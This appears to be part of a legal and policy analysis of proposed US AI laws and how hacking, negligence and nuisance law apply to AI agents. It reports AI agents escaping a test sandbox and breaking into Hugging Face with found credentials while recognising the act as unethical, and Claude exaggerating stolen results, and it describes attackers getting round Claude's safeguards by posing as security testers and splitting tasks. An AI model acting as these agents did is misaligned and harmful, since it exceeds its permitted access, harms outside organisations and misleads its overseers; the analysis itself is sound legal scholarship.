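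A similar dispute may have delayed a Senate bill. In July, Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relayed a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic had put the three senators' agreement on hold. The reported dispute was over whether Commerce should have continuing powers to seek injunctions as well as receive disclosures. This account is second-hand and comes from unnamed sources.

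### Should federal law replace the state laws?

Attempts to block state AI laws predate these bills. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. President Trump responded in December with an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The order also put some broadband funding at risk for states with "onerous" laws. Congress can displace state laws by statute, but Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate them.

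In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan had already faced significant pushback over preemption. The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills, including FRONTIER.

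FRONTIER's preemption clause covers a narrower subject but has no expiry date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still enforce general laws, so a victim could sue for negligence, and they could still protect children and regulate businesses that use AI. The word "new" leaves it unclear what would happen to existing laws. But Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, according to Trahan's office, federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

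The clause goes further than Trahan's summary, which presents it as matching the functions that the federal law takes over. The federal duty to report applies only to developers of models above 10^26 operations, but the ban on state duties protects anyone who builds or trains an AI model. If a company lost control of a small model trained for hacking, it would have no duty to report under FRONTIER, and no state could create one. This may be a drafting mistake, but it would matter a good deal for cyberattacks, because models below the frontier can also break into a payroll company.

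The best argument for preemption is that a serious AI attack is a national problem. Federal agencies have the threat intelligence to understand it and can warn power companies in every state. A developer that is still containing an attack should be writing one report instead of four with different deadlines. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), made a broader case for preemption at a debate on 1 December. He warned that states could define AI products differently and that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most.

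The point about small businesses is less persuasive here, because frontier reporting laws cover few of them. CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through the extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption. That estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions and is very weak evidence of what incident reports cost, particularly when three states already share a definition.

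Opponents' best argument is that states can correct a bad law sooner than Congress can. The Hugging Face breach exposed the weakness of SB 53's definition in July, and by November California officials had recommended a wider one. If FRONTIER had already displaced SB 53, California would have had to wait for Congress. Under the bill, Commerce could raise the size thresholds for coverage, which would exempt more companies, but could not lower them to cover smaller ones.

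In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that they feared the industry would "weaponize" it in court. One signatory was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own frontier AI bill failed after the White House opposed it. At the December debate he said of FRONTIER that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The three-year limit was in the June draft, but FRONTIER as introduced has no time limit, which makes his objection stronger.

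Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Trahan has since moved towards a federal floor, which would displace weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in place. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, Anthropic would accept preemption only if the federal law was at least as strong as its own proposal, and wanted it to be "surgical".

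A federal floor is the better choice while nobody has much experience with these laws, but someone has to decide whether the state or federal law is more protective. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises this question about Trahan's proposal. If California adopted a 48-hour deadline but kept its present definition of an incident, its law would be stricter than FRONTIER on timing and weaker on what counts as an incident. Courts could compare the laws provision by provision, but a developer might then have to follow a mixture of both. Congress could remove much of the burden by requiring states to accept a copy of the federal report, with any extra details they need attached.

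### Where the bills stood in early December

In September, Obernolte hoped the House Energy and Commerce Committee would hold a hearing on FRONTIER in November and the House could vote in December on a package that included it. By then, the House Science Committee had approved eleven bills from the June draft, but FRONTIER was not among them. Saxena found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

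Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the midterm elections on 3 November, which changed the bill's prospects. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with the federal floor. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. She had not released the full text by 29 November. At the start of December, she was still rewriting the bill and the House had not voted on it. It is unclear whether the committee ever held the hearing.

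Moran's bill was introduced in June, and no later action on it is known. Moran has since become co-chair of a new House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with Beyer, a sponsor of the 2024 bill. Anthropic's draft had no public sponsor when Baker Botts described it on 5 November as one of several competing proposals. The Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. He was also drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

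Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by 3 January 2027 lapses and has to be reintroduced. Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House, enough to pass Trahan's version without Obernolte. In the Senate they will have 56, four short of the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster. A bill would also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. CBS News' *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"* reported on 29 November that Trump still opposed guardrails on AI because he wanted to win the race with China.

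## Computer-crime law applied to AI agents

Whether a developer breaks the law when its agent breaks into someone's computer unasked depends mostly on hacking law. None of the reporting bills in Congress would settle that question. The main federal hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), which carries criminal penalties and gives victims a limited right to sue. Congress wrote it with human hackers in mind. *AI Gone Rogue*, an August alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), pointed out that no court had yet addressed how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

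### The federal offences, element by element

The CFAA protects almost any computer connected to the internet. Five of its offences might apply to the Hugging Face breach.

| Offence | Required mental state | Required result | Fit with the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking information, (a)(2) | Intentional access without authorisation | Obtaining information | Good, except for intent |
| Fraud, (a)(4) | Knowing access, with intent to defraud | Obtaining something of value | Poor, since the agents wanted to fool OpenAI's own test |
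| Sending harmful code, (a)(5)(A) | Knowing transmission and intentional damage | Damage | Poor, since the agents wanted information |
| Reckless damage, (a)(5)(B) | Intentional access, recklessness about damage | Damage | Arguable on damage, weak on intent |
| Damage and loss, (a)(5)(C) | Intentional access only | Damage and loss | Arguable on damage, weak on intent |

The lack of authorisation is easy to prove. The agents logged in with other people's credentials and exploited flaws to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Finding credentials in a public dataset does not give anyone permission to use them, just as finding a house key in the street does not give permission to use it.

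Damage is harder to prove under the CFAA, which defines it as an impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. Courts have disagreed about whether copying files alone counts as damage. It is similarly unclear whether copying is harm to property under the EU AI Act. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models and datasets, but a prosecutor could still argue that a server running an intruder's commands has lost its integrity. The offence of taking information avoids this problem because it does not require damage.

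"Loss" is a separate term that covers a victim's reasonable costs of responding to an attack. Hugging Face had such costs because it had to investigate the breach and replace credentials.

### Whose intent counts

Every offence in the table requires a person who intended to gain access, or at least knew they were gaining it, and the case against OpenAI is weakest on this point.

Cohen and her colleagues think the offence of reckless damage offers a way round the problem. A company that gives a very capable model hacking tasks, turns off its safeguards and leaves it some connection to the outside world may have recklessly disregarded a known risk. That may well be true of OpenAI, but recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the offence still requires intentional access. A company that carelessly lets an agent loose has been reckless about the access itself, and the CFAA has no offence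 of reckless access.

The alert relies on two earlier cases, both of which involved deliberate access. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program had spread across and damaged university, government and military computers. He had not directed it from machine to machine, and the court did not require proof that he wanted to cause damage, but he had written the program to enter other people's computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a remote software update unintentionally damaged a customer's car, but Porsche had sent the update on purpose. These cases make it easier to hold someone responsible for unintended damage after deliberate access. They are less useful against OpenAI, which had put its agents in a sandbox to prevent access to outside computers, even if the sandbox was a poor one.

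A prosecutor might look for intent in the agents instead. METR found that many of them recognised the attack as unethical and joined anyway, which would be damning evidence against a human employee. American companies can be criminally liable for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for the company's benefit. But a model is not a legal person and cannot commit a crime, so there is no employee's offence to attribute to the company.

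Courts could treat agents like employees for this purpose, but the best evidence against OpenAI would then be the reasoning its models wrote out as they worked. A developer whose models wrote nothing down would be safer in court, even though its models would be harder to supervise.

That leaves OpenAI's staff, who intended the agents to hack practice targets. Nobody has produced evidence that anyone wanted them to enter Hugging Face. A prosecutor could try to show wilful blindness, which means believing something is very probably true and deliberately avoiding confirming it. Courts often treat this as equivalent to knowledge. OpenAI's responders let a test continue after the alert of 27 June, and the company resumed its tests two days after finding its package server compromised. These decisions suggest poor judgement and communication more than a deliberate effort not to know.

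Knowledge of the warning signs was also scattered across the company. Some American courts let a jury combine what different employees knew, but this doesn't create an intention that none of them had.

The argument against Anthropic over its three break-ins is even weaker. Cohen and her colleagues report that the company told its models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left some test environments connected. Anthropic therefore apparently believed the environments were offline. After the summer of 2026, any developer will find it harder to claim that it did not foresee an escape.

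The executive order of 2 June that set up voluntary testing of frontier models also directed the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order makes a prosecution more likely but no easier to win, because a president can't create a crime by executive order. Ballard Spahr's alert therefore overstates the change when it warns that companies may now face liability that did not exist a few months earlier.

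The alert also advises companies to record why they removed each safeguard, what containment they relied on and who approved the decision. That is sensible, but the record could also help a prosecutor if it shows that staff identified the danger and went ahead with an obviously weak sandbox.

### What a victim must prove

A victim can sue under the CFAA for compensation or an injunction, normally within two years. It must show a violation of the Act and one of a few listed harms, such as physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, or at least $5,000 of losses in a year. The cost of Hugging Face's investigation alone would meet the $5,000 threshold. Hugging Face would need to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities, whereas a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

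Intentional access remains an obstacle in a civil suit under the CFAA, because the suit depends on the same offences. The CFAA also bars such suits over the negligent design or manufacture of software. Hugging Face has shown no sign of suing, but if it did, it would therefore do better to complain about how OpenAI ran its agents than about how it trained the model.

### The lawsuit against OpenAI

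Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. According to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026), LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided that somebody had to sue after Hugging Face indicated that it would not take legal action and Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face.

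LASST's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on California's hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that a person violates the act by "knowingly and without permission" accessing a computer or causing somebody else to access it. LASST also accuses OpenAI of taking or using Hugging Face's data and introducing a "computer contaminant", roughly a harmful program.

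This law suits the case better than the CFAA because it expressly covers a company that causes access without carrying it out itself. A court therefore need not decide whether the agents' actions were OpenAI's own. But the company must still have acted knowingly. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST alleges employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or wilful blindness. The group points to OpenAI's decisions to disable cyber safeguards and to set the agents tasks they could not solve as intended.

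These allegations show more clearly that OpenAI took a serious risk than that it knew about the break-in. LASST's case becomes much stronger if it can prove that someone at OpenAI knew before the July tests that agents had already used exposed Hugging Face tokens. METR could not examine that question, but a court can order a company to hand over its emails.

LASST also cites AB 316, a California law that took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore couldn't use that defence, but a plaintiff would still have to prove the rest of the claim. In a hacking case, that includes knowledge, and LASST's evidence has a gap on that point.

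#### Standing and the choice of an injunction

LASST sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs challenge business practices that break other laws, provided they lost money or property because of the practice. It cannot sue under the hacking law itself because only the owners of the affected computers and data can sue under it, and LASST was not hacked.

LASST claims a loss of staff time, saying that its employees diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the breach. In 2023 the California Supreme Court let the California Medical Association sue the insurer Aetna on a similar basis. The association had diverted staff to respond to a policy that threatened its existing mission, and the court counted that staff time as a loss as long as the work was separate from preparing the lawsuit. OpenAI will presumably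 argue that briefing people about AI accidents is LASST's ordinary work rather than a diversion from other projects.

LASST seeks no damages because it sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which allows private plaintiffs to get an injunction or the return of money, but not compensation. LASST has little to recover anyway. Whitmer told Axios that he hoped an injunction would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that the complaint lists other attacks, including those on RubyGems and Australian government websites, to show that OpenAI's agents are likely to escape again.

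One requested order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer without authorisation. OpenAI could reply that it has never knowingly done so. An order to isolate tests, monitor agents and stop a run after an escape would be more useful, because a judge could check whether the company had obeyed it. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that LASST also wants changes to OpenAI's development practices, so the court could issue a more specific order.

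OpenAI called the breach a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit". No ruling in the case is known.

### State and federal investigations

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in September, and his office subpoenaed OpenAI around the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) described a wider inquiry into cyber incidents involving the company but did not name the law OpenAI might have broken. It asserted that developers have a legal responsibility to stop their models from carrying out attacks, including during testing.

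Bonta sued on 16 November in the same court as LASST. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the Unfair Competition Law. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community shares, such as a factory polluting a town's air. Neither claim necessarily requires proof that anyone intended to enter Hugging Face's servers. Bonta can instead argue that OpenAI secured and monitored its tests badly, which fits the evidence much better.

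The Attorney General has other advantages over LASST. He can sue under the Unfair Competition Law without having lost money, and he can seek civil penalties. He also alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its tests under strict controls with constant oversight. If its records contradict those assurances, he may not need to settle any question about an agent's state of mind. According to cash.ch's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken*, he stressed that the victim noticed the attack before OpenAI did.

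The nuisance claim is less certain, because a break-in at one company looks more like a private injury than a public one. Bonta answers partly that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI objects that he has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This is a reasonable complaint about fairness, since models from Anthropic, Google and Meta have also broken into outside systems during tests, but it is a poor defence to a claim that the danger was foreseeable.

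The Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that Iowa's attorney general is leading a group from 15 states, including Texas and Utah, that has asked OpenAI for information. On 28 September, Florida asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. It began looking into AI companies before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents, each more than 50 pages. PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy* reports that the agency wants their marketing materials, privacy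 policies and records of safety incidents. It has not announced a charge against either company.

The request for marketing materials suggests a possible deception case, in which the FTC could compare what the companies promised about safety with what happened. An unfairness case would require substantial injury to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid. Hugging Face is a business, so the FTC would probably need to focus on its users, such as the owner of the large private file that the agents took.

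FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson dislikes treating AI systems like people. He said in September that if somebody tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. That reasoning works well when a criminal directs a model. In the Hugging Face breach, nobody told the model to attack the company, so the FTC has to show what OpenAI itself did wrong.

### The Senate hearing and the case for using existing law

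The day after LASST sued, a Senate homeland security subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI". Its chairman, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, argued that AI agents are products and that companies should pay when those products cause damage. Sam Altman did not attend. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation, while OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday.

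Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, gave the most detailed legal testimony. He pointed to state negligence and product-liability law and to laws against unfair and deceptive practices. He considered the common law, which judges develop case by case, strong because it can apply old principles to new situations. He was more doubtful about hacking law because prosecutors may have to prove an intent that legislators defined for human offenders.

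This is a good argument for testing existing law first. A court deciding Bonta's case will have logs, emails and witnesses, while a legislator has to guess what the next accident will look like. The administration has its own reasons to agree, since Trump has cited the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies as an alternative to new rules.

Court cases are slow, though, and many settle without setting a precedent. Ohm told Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, that the country was heading for "a lot of confusing case law" and that clear legislation would be preferable. He urged lawmakers to consider strict liability when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. That rule would probably not have covered the Hugging Face incident, because the agents stole information but injured nobody.

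METR's president, Chris Painter, warned that agents now do so much, so fast, that people often cannot supervise them in detail, and that companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). This makes the question of intent more pressing, because under a law that depends on what a person knew, a company that leaves more of the monitoring to AI may become harder to convict. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

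### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley's own answer is the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill he sponsors with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. The bill separates those who run an agent from those who build it. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, describes the two rules:

- **Operators** would come under the CFAA if they knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.
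- **Developers** would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards against it.

Suppose an insurance broker uses a commercial AI agent to collect rivals' prices, and the agent breaks into a rival's server. If the broker had seen it guessing passwords the week before and kept using it, the broker would probably be liable as an operator. If the broker had no warning, the rival could still sue the developer, which may have known from its own tests that the agent could hack. The developer's liability would then depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable.

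OpenAI was both operator and developer in the Hugging Face breach. It knew its models could hack, because it was measuring how well they did it. Under the bill, a court would consider whether the sandbox and monitoring were reasonable, and whether resuming the tests on 7 July was reckless. The bill addresses the main weakness in the CFAA case, because nobody would have to prove that OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face.

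Read literally, MeriTalk's summary of the operator rule describes an *agent* that acts recklessly, which would leave courts trying to assess a machine's state of mind. Hawley was clearer in an opinion article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, where he wrote that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". The bill should apply the recklessness standard to the person who decides to run the agent.

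Hawley's article also described the criminal rule for developers more narrowly, as applying when they *know* that their agents are capable of criminal conduct. "Had reason to know" is a much lower standard, which would let prosecutors charge a developer that never noticed its model's hacking ability but should have. The difference matters because Murphy said that the bill would make company heads develop responsibly "or face prison time".

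The federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators and developers that commit, attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offence. This power might have let a state act against OpenAI without relying on nuisance law.

On 1 October, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that the senators had introduced the bill. No later action on it is known, and it faces the same January deadline as the reporting bills.

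### Objections to the bill

The bill could discourage security research. Researchers who test what a model can do often have to turn off its safeguards, as OpenAI did. A university group that did this would be an operator, and it would know that the agent could hack. If the agent escaped through a previously unknown flaw, the group might have to persuade a jury that its sandbox had been good enough. A large company can bear that risk more easily than a university can.

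In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. That policy does not bind victims or state attorneys general, so the bill would need its own exemption. The exemption should require real precautions, such as isolating the test and stopping it after an escape. Without that requirement, OpenAI could claim the exemption for its July test, since the test was in a sense research.

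"Reasonable safeguards" is also vague. A jury could find GPT-6 Astra's record of refusing most, but not all, forbidden cyber requests either impressive or alarming. Civil courts routinely decide what is reasonable, and the loser pays money, but a criminal defendant deserves clearer warning of what the law forbids. Congress could keep the broad standard for civil suits and reserve criminal charges for more clearly defined conduct, such as continuing to run an agent after learning that it had broken into an outside system.

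Senators' most common objection at the hearing was competition with China. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa, both Republicans, stressed the need to stay competitive. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, also worried that slowing down would put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not impose similar limits. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let rogue agents operate freely in its economy.

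Liability would impose some costs on American developers that American courts would struggle to impose on Chinese ones. But the bill wouldn't stop anyone from building a capable model. The main expense would be better containment and monitoring. An agent that accidentally attacks American companies also gives the United States little advantage over China.

RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) objects to the bill on the principle that the people who commit a crime should answer for it. It compares the bill to making car manufacturers pay when robbers escape in their cars. The comparison doesn't fit the Hugging Face breach, which a model carried out without a person directing it to. It is more persuasive when a person deliberately uses a model to attack someone, although even then the developer may have been able to see what its customer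 was doing.

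## When a person uses a model to attack: the 2025 espionage campaign

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that some of its customers were using Claude to break into other organisations' computers. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. People chose the targets, so this was misuse rather than an attack nobody ordered.

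The group went after roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins. The attackers told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also divided the work into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude looked for weaknesses, got into some networks, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. People approved the main decisions, such as when to start breaking in and what to take.

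Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In sworn testimony to Congress in December 2025, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, gave a preliminary estimate that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team under one human operator (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

According to Graham, Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. It spent the next ten days working out how far the campaign extended, banning accounts as it found them. It also told the authorities and industry partners, and notified affected organisations "as appropriate", which leaves it unclear whether it notified all 30 targets.

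### Doubts about the evidence

Nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic. Its report names no victims and contains no technical traces, such as internet addresses, that outsiders could check, although the company says it shared such details with partners. Graham testified that Anthropic had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-backed group was responsible, but the report does not explain how Anthropic identified the group. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that China's Foreign Ministry responded that the country does not support hacking, and quotes the security researcher Kevin Beaumont as saying that the attackers "aren't inventing something new here".

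Other researchers doubted how independently the model had worked. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen said the campaign looked more like advanced automation under human direction than true autonomy. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found much of the account plausible but probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks trivial but found it new and frightening that the AI had largely coordinated them itself.

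Anthropic's own report partly supports the sceptics. Claude often exaggerated its results, reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its claims. The 80–90% figure also depends on how one counts the work. If a person decides to attack a ministry and a model then runs a thousand scans, the person has done very little of the work but made the decision that matters most in a criminal case.

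### Duty and reasonable care

A victim of such a campaign will probably never get the spies into court, so it may consider suing the developer. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that lawsuits against AI companies would most likely rest on negligence. Possible plaintiffs include the company whose defences failed, its employees, customers whose data leaked, and shareholders. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ramakrishnan considers negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law.

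The victim must first show that the developer owed it a duty of care. People generally have to avoid physically harming strangers through their own carelessness, but they don't have to protect strangers from somebody else's crime. An exception applies to people whose own conduct makes the harm more likely, such as a man who lends his car to a friend he knows is drunk. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer could similarly be negligent if it carelessly entrusts a highly dangerous model to somebody.

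A developer would reply that it sells a general tool to millions of people and cannot be responsible for what all of them do. This argument is weaker for a closed model like Claude, which runs on computers that its developer controls or rents, with every request handled by the developer's service. The developer is therefore providing a service throughout an attack, even if unknowingly, rather than selling a product that someone later misuses.

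The victim must then prove a breach, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat that lacked a working radio receiver. Most tugboats lacked one too, but the court still found a breach because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. An AI developer therefore cannot defend weak monitoring simply by showing that its rivals' monitoring is no better.

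Kierans and his co-authors also argue that voluntary standards, such as NIST's framework for managing AI risks, already carry legal force. The framework's guidance suggests having a plan to halt a dangerous system, and they conclude that many companies without a public plan appear to be breaching a duty. This conclusion goes too far, because a court may treat a voluntary standard as evidence of reasonable care but need not adopt it, and the missing plan must also have caused the victim's loss.

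In the GTG-1002 case, a victim would point to the thousands of requests the attackers sent, at times several a second, and ask why Anthropic took up to two weeks to notice. Anthropic would answer that real security testers do similar work with the same tools, and that the attackers worked hard to disguise themselves. A court might want to know how much it would have cost to check that customers who claimed to be testing an organisation's defences had its permission.

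### Cause and the attacker's crime

To prove factual cause, the victim must show that it would have escaped the harm if the developer had been careful. Whether it can do so depends partly on how autonomously Claude acted, which is disputed. If the model did the work of ten people, a victim can argue that the group could not have attacked so many organisations without it. If AI agents add little to hacking tools that have existed for decades, as some sceptics believe, the break-in might have happened anyway.

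A state-backed group could also have hired more hackers or used another company's model. Anthropic wrote that the case probably reflects how attackers use frontier models in general. Factual cause is easier to prove when the attacker is an amateur who could not have carried out the attack without the model, so developers may face stronger claims over attacks by petty criminals than over state-backed espionage.

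The developer can also argue that the attacker's crime was an intervening cause, a later act that breaks the legal connection between the developer's carelessness and the harm. American courts mostly reject this defence if the crime was foreseeable, particularly if the defendant's conduct was careless because it created a risk of that crime. A landlord who ignores a broken front-door lock may be liable when an intruder attacks a tenant, because the lock was there to keep intruders out.

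The developer need only have foreseen the general kind of crime, not the particular victim or method. Anthropic would struggle to deny that it foresaw hacking. Graham testified that his team had tracked models' hacking abilities since late 2022, and in June 2025 the company had identified an earlier attacker who used Claude during intrusions. Anthropic has since published more evidence. Malpedia's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), an entry in a malware database, also lists a misuse report that the company published in September 2026, with labels for 37 groups or cases. Rivals who read these reports have also been warned that people use models for hacking.

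Some plaintiffs are already suing developers over crimes by users. Ramakrishnan cites a December 2025 complaint alleging that a chatbot encouraged a user's delusions about his mother before he killed her. Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* describes wrongful-death claims against OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University. Those plaintiffs argue that Section 230, a federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what other people post, does not cover a product that reasons and talks with its users. A hacking victim should find Section 230 easier to overcome, since breaking into a server is not publishing. The causal connection may also be more direct, because Claude carried out much of the espionage attack itself, whereas the chatbots in these lawsuits allegedly influenced a person who then killed.

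### Which losses count

A victim who proves all this may still recover nothing if it lost only money. Negligence plaintiffs can usually recover for injury or property damage, and for income lost as a result, but not for purely financial losses. California's Supreme Court applied this rule in 2019 to businesses near a huge gas leak in Los Angeles that had lost customers when thousands of residents moved out.

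Courts adopted the rule partly because one accident can cause financial losses for an almost unlimited number of people. A cyberattack can do the same. Lorry drivers, shops and factories may all lose money if an attack shuts down a port.

There are exceptions, particularly where the two sides already had a relationship. In 2018 Pennsylvania's highest court let employees of UPMC, a large hospital group, sue it for financial losses after thieves stole their data from its computers. UPMC had required the employees to provide the data and then stored it, allegedly without adequate security. An AI developer normally has no such relationship with an organisation that one of its users attacks.

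The victims of GTG-1002 would have particular trouble with this rule, because the group stole information and, as far as anyone knows, injured nobody. Ramakrishnan calls such a gap a "remedial black hole". He proposes that courts recognise a duty to prevent financial or emotional harm when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would, for example by hacking. The proposal would limit the number of new claims by covering only conduct that is already illegal for people, but it is not current law.

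Licences have also protected software makers, typically by excluding most promises about quality and capping the damages a customer can claim, often at about what the customer paid. After a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers in July 2024, Delta Air Lines said it had lost about $500 million, and CrowdStrike pointed to the cap in the companies' contract. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta continue with a claim of gross negligence, a more extreme kind of carelessness to which such caps often do not apply.

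A licence binds only those who agree to it. If a criminal uses Claude to attack a clinic that has never been Anthropic's customer, Anthropic's terms do not limit the clinic's claim. But the clinic probably did accept a cap on liability from the maker of the insecure software that let the attacker in. The clinic may therefore be freer to sue Anthropic than the software maker.

### Safety reports as evidence

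System cards and test results could help either side in a lawsuit. If a card reports that a model can break into well-defended networks, the victim can use it to prove that the developer foresaw misuse. If the card also describes careful tests and close monitoring, the developer can use it to prove reasonable care. Some results could support both arguments. For example, GPT-6 Astra refused most, but not all, forbidden cyber requests.

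Kierans and his co-authors expect good records to help companies. They cite nuclear industry research involving judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that comprehensive records of how an operator governs risk can significantly reduce its exposure to liability. Ramakrishnan fears that liability will discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. He finds this especially disturbing because society depends on developers to discover them.

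Both may be right, because records of a danger a company found help it if it dealt with the danger and hurt it if it did little. But a developer has to decide whether to run a test before it knows the result. Regulators often make that decision for nuclear operators, while most tests of AI models are still voluntary, so Ramakrishnan's worry seems more serious for AI.

Suppose a developer suspects that people can get its model to hack by posing as security testers. If the developer runs a test and finds that the trick works 30% of the time, a victim's lawyers can demand the result. Without a test, the victim would have to pay experts to show that a reasonable developer would have run one and what it would have found. Not testing doesn't fully protect the developer, but it makes the victim's case slower and more expensive.

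The developer might instead run the test and write down as little as possible. It could also have its lawyers commission the work and then claim that the results are confidential legal advice, but courts do not always accept that claim. In 2020 a federal court rejected a similar one and ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on its data breach.

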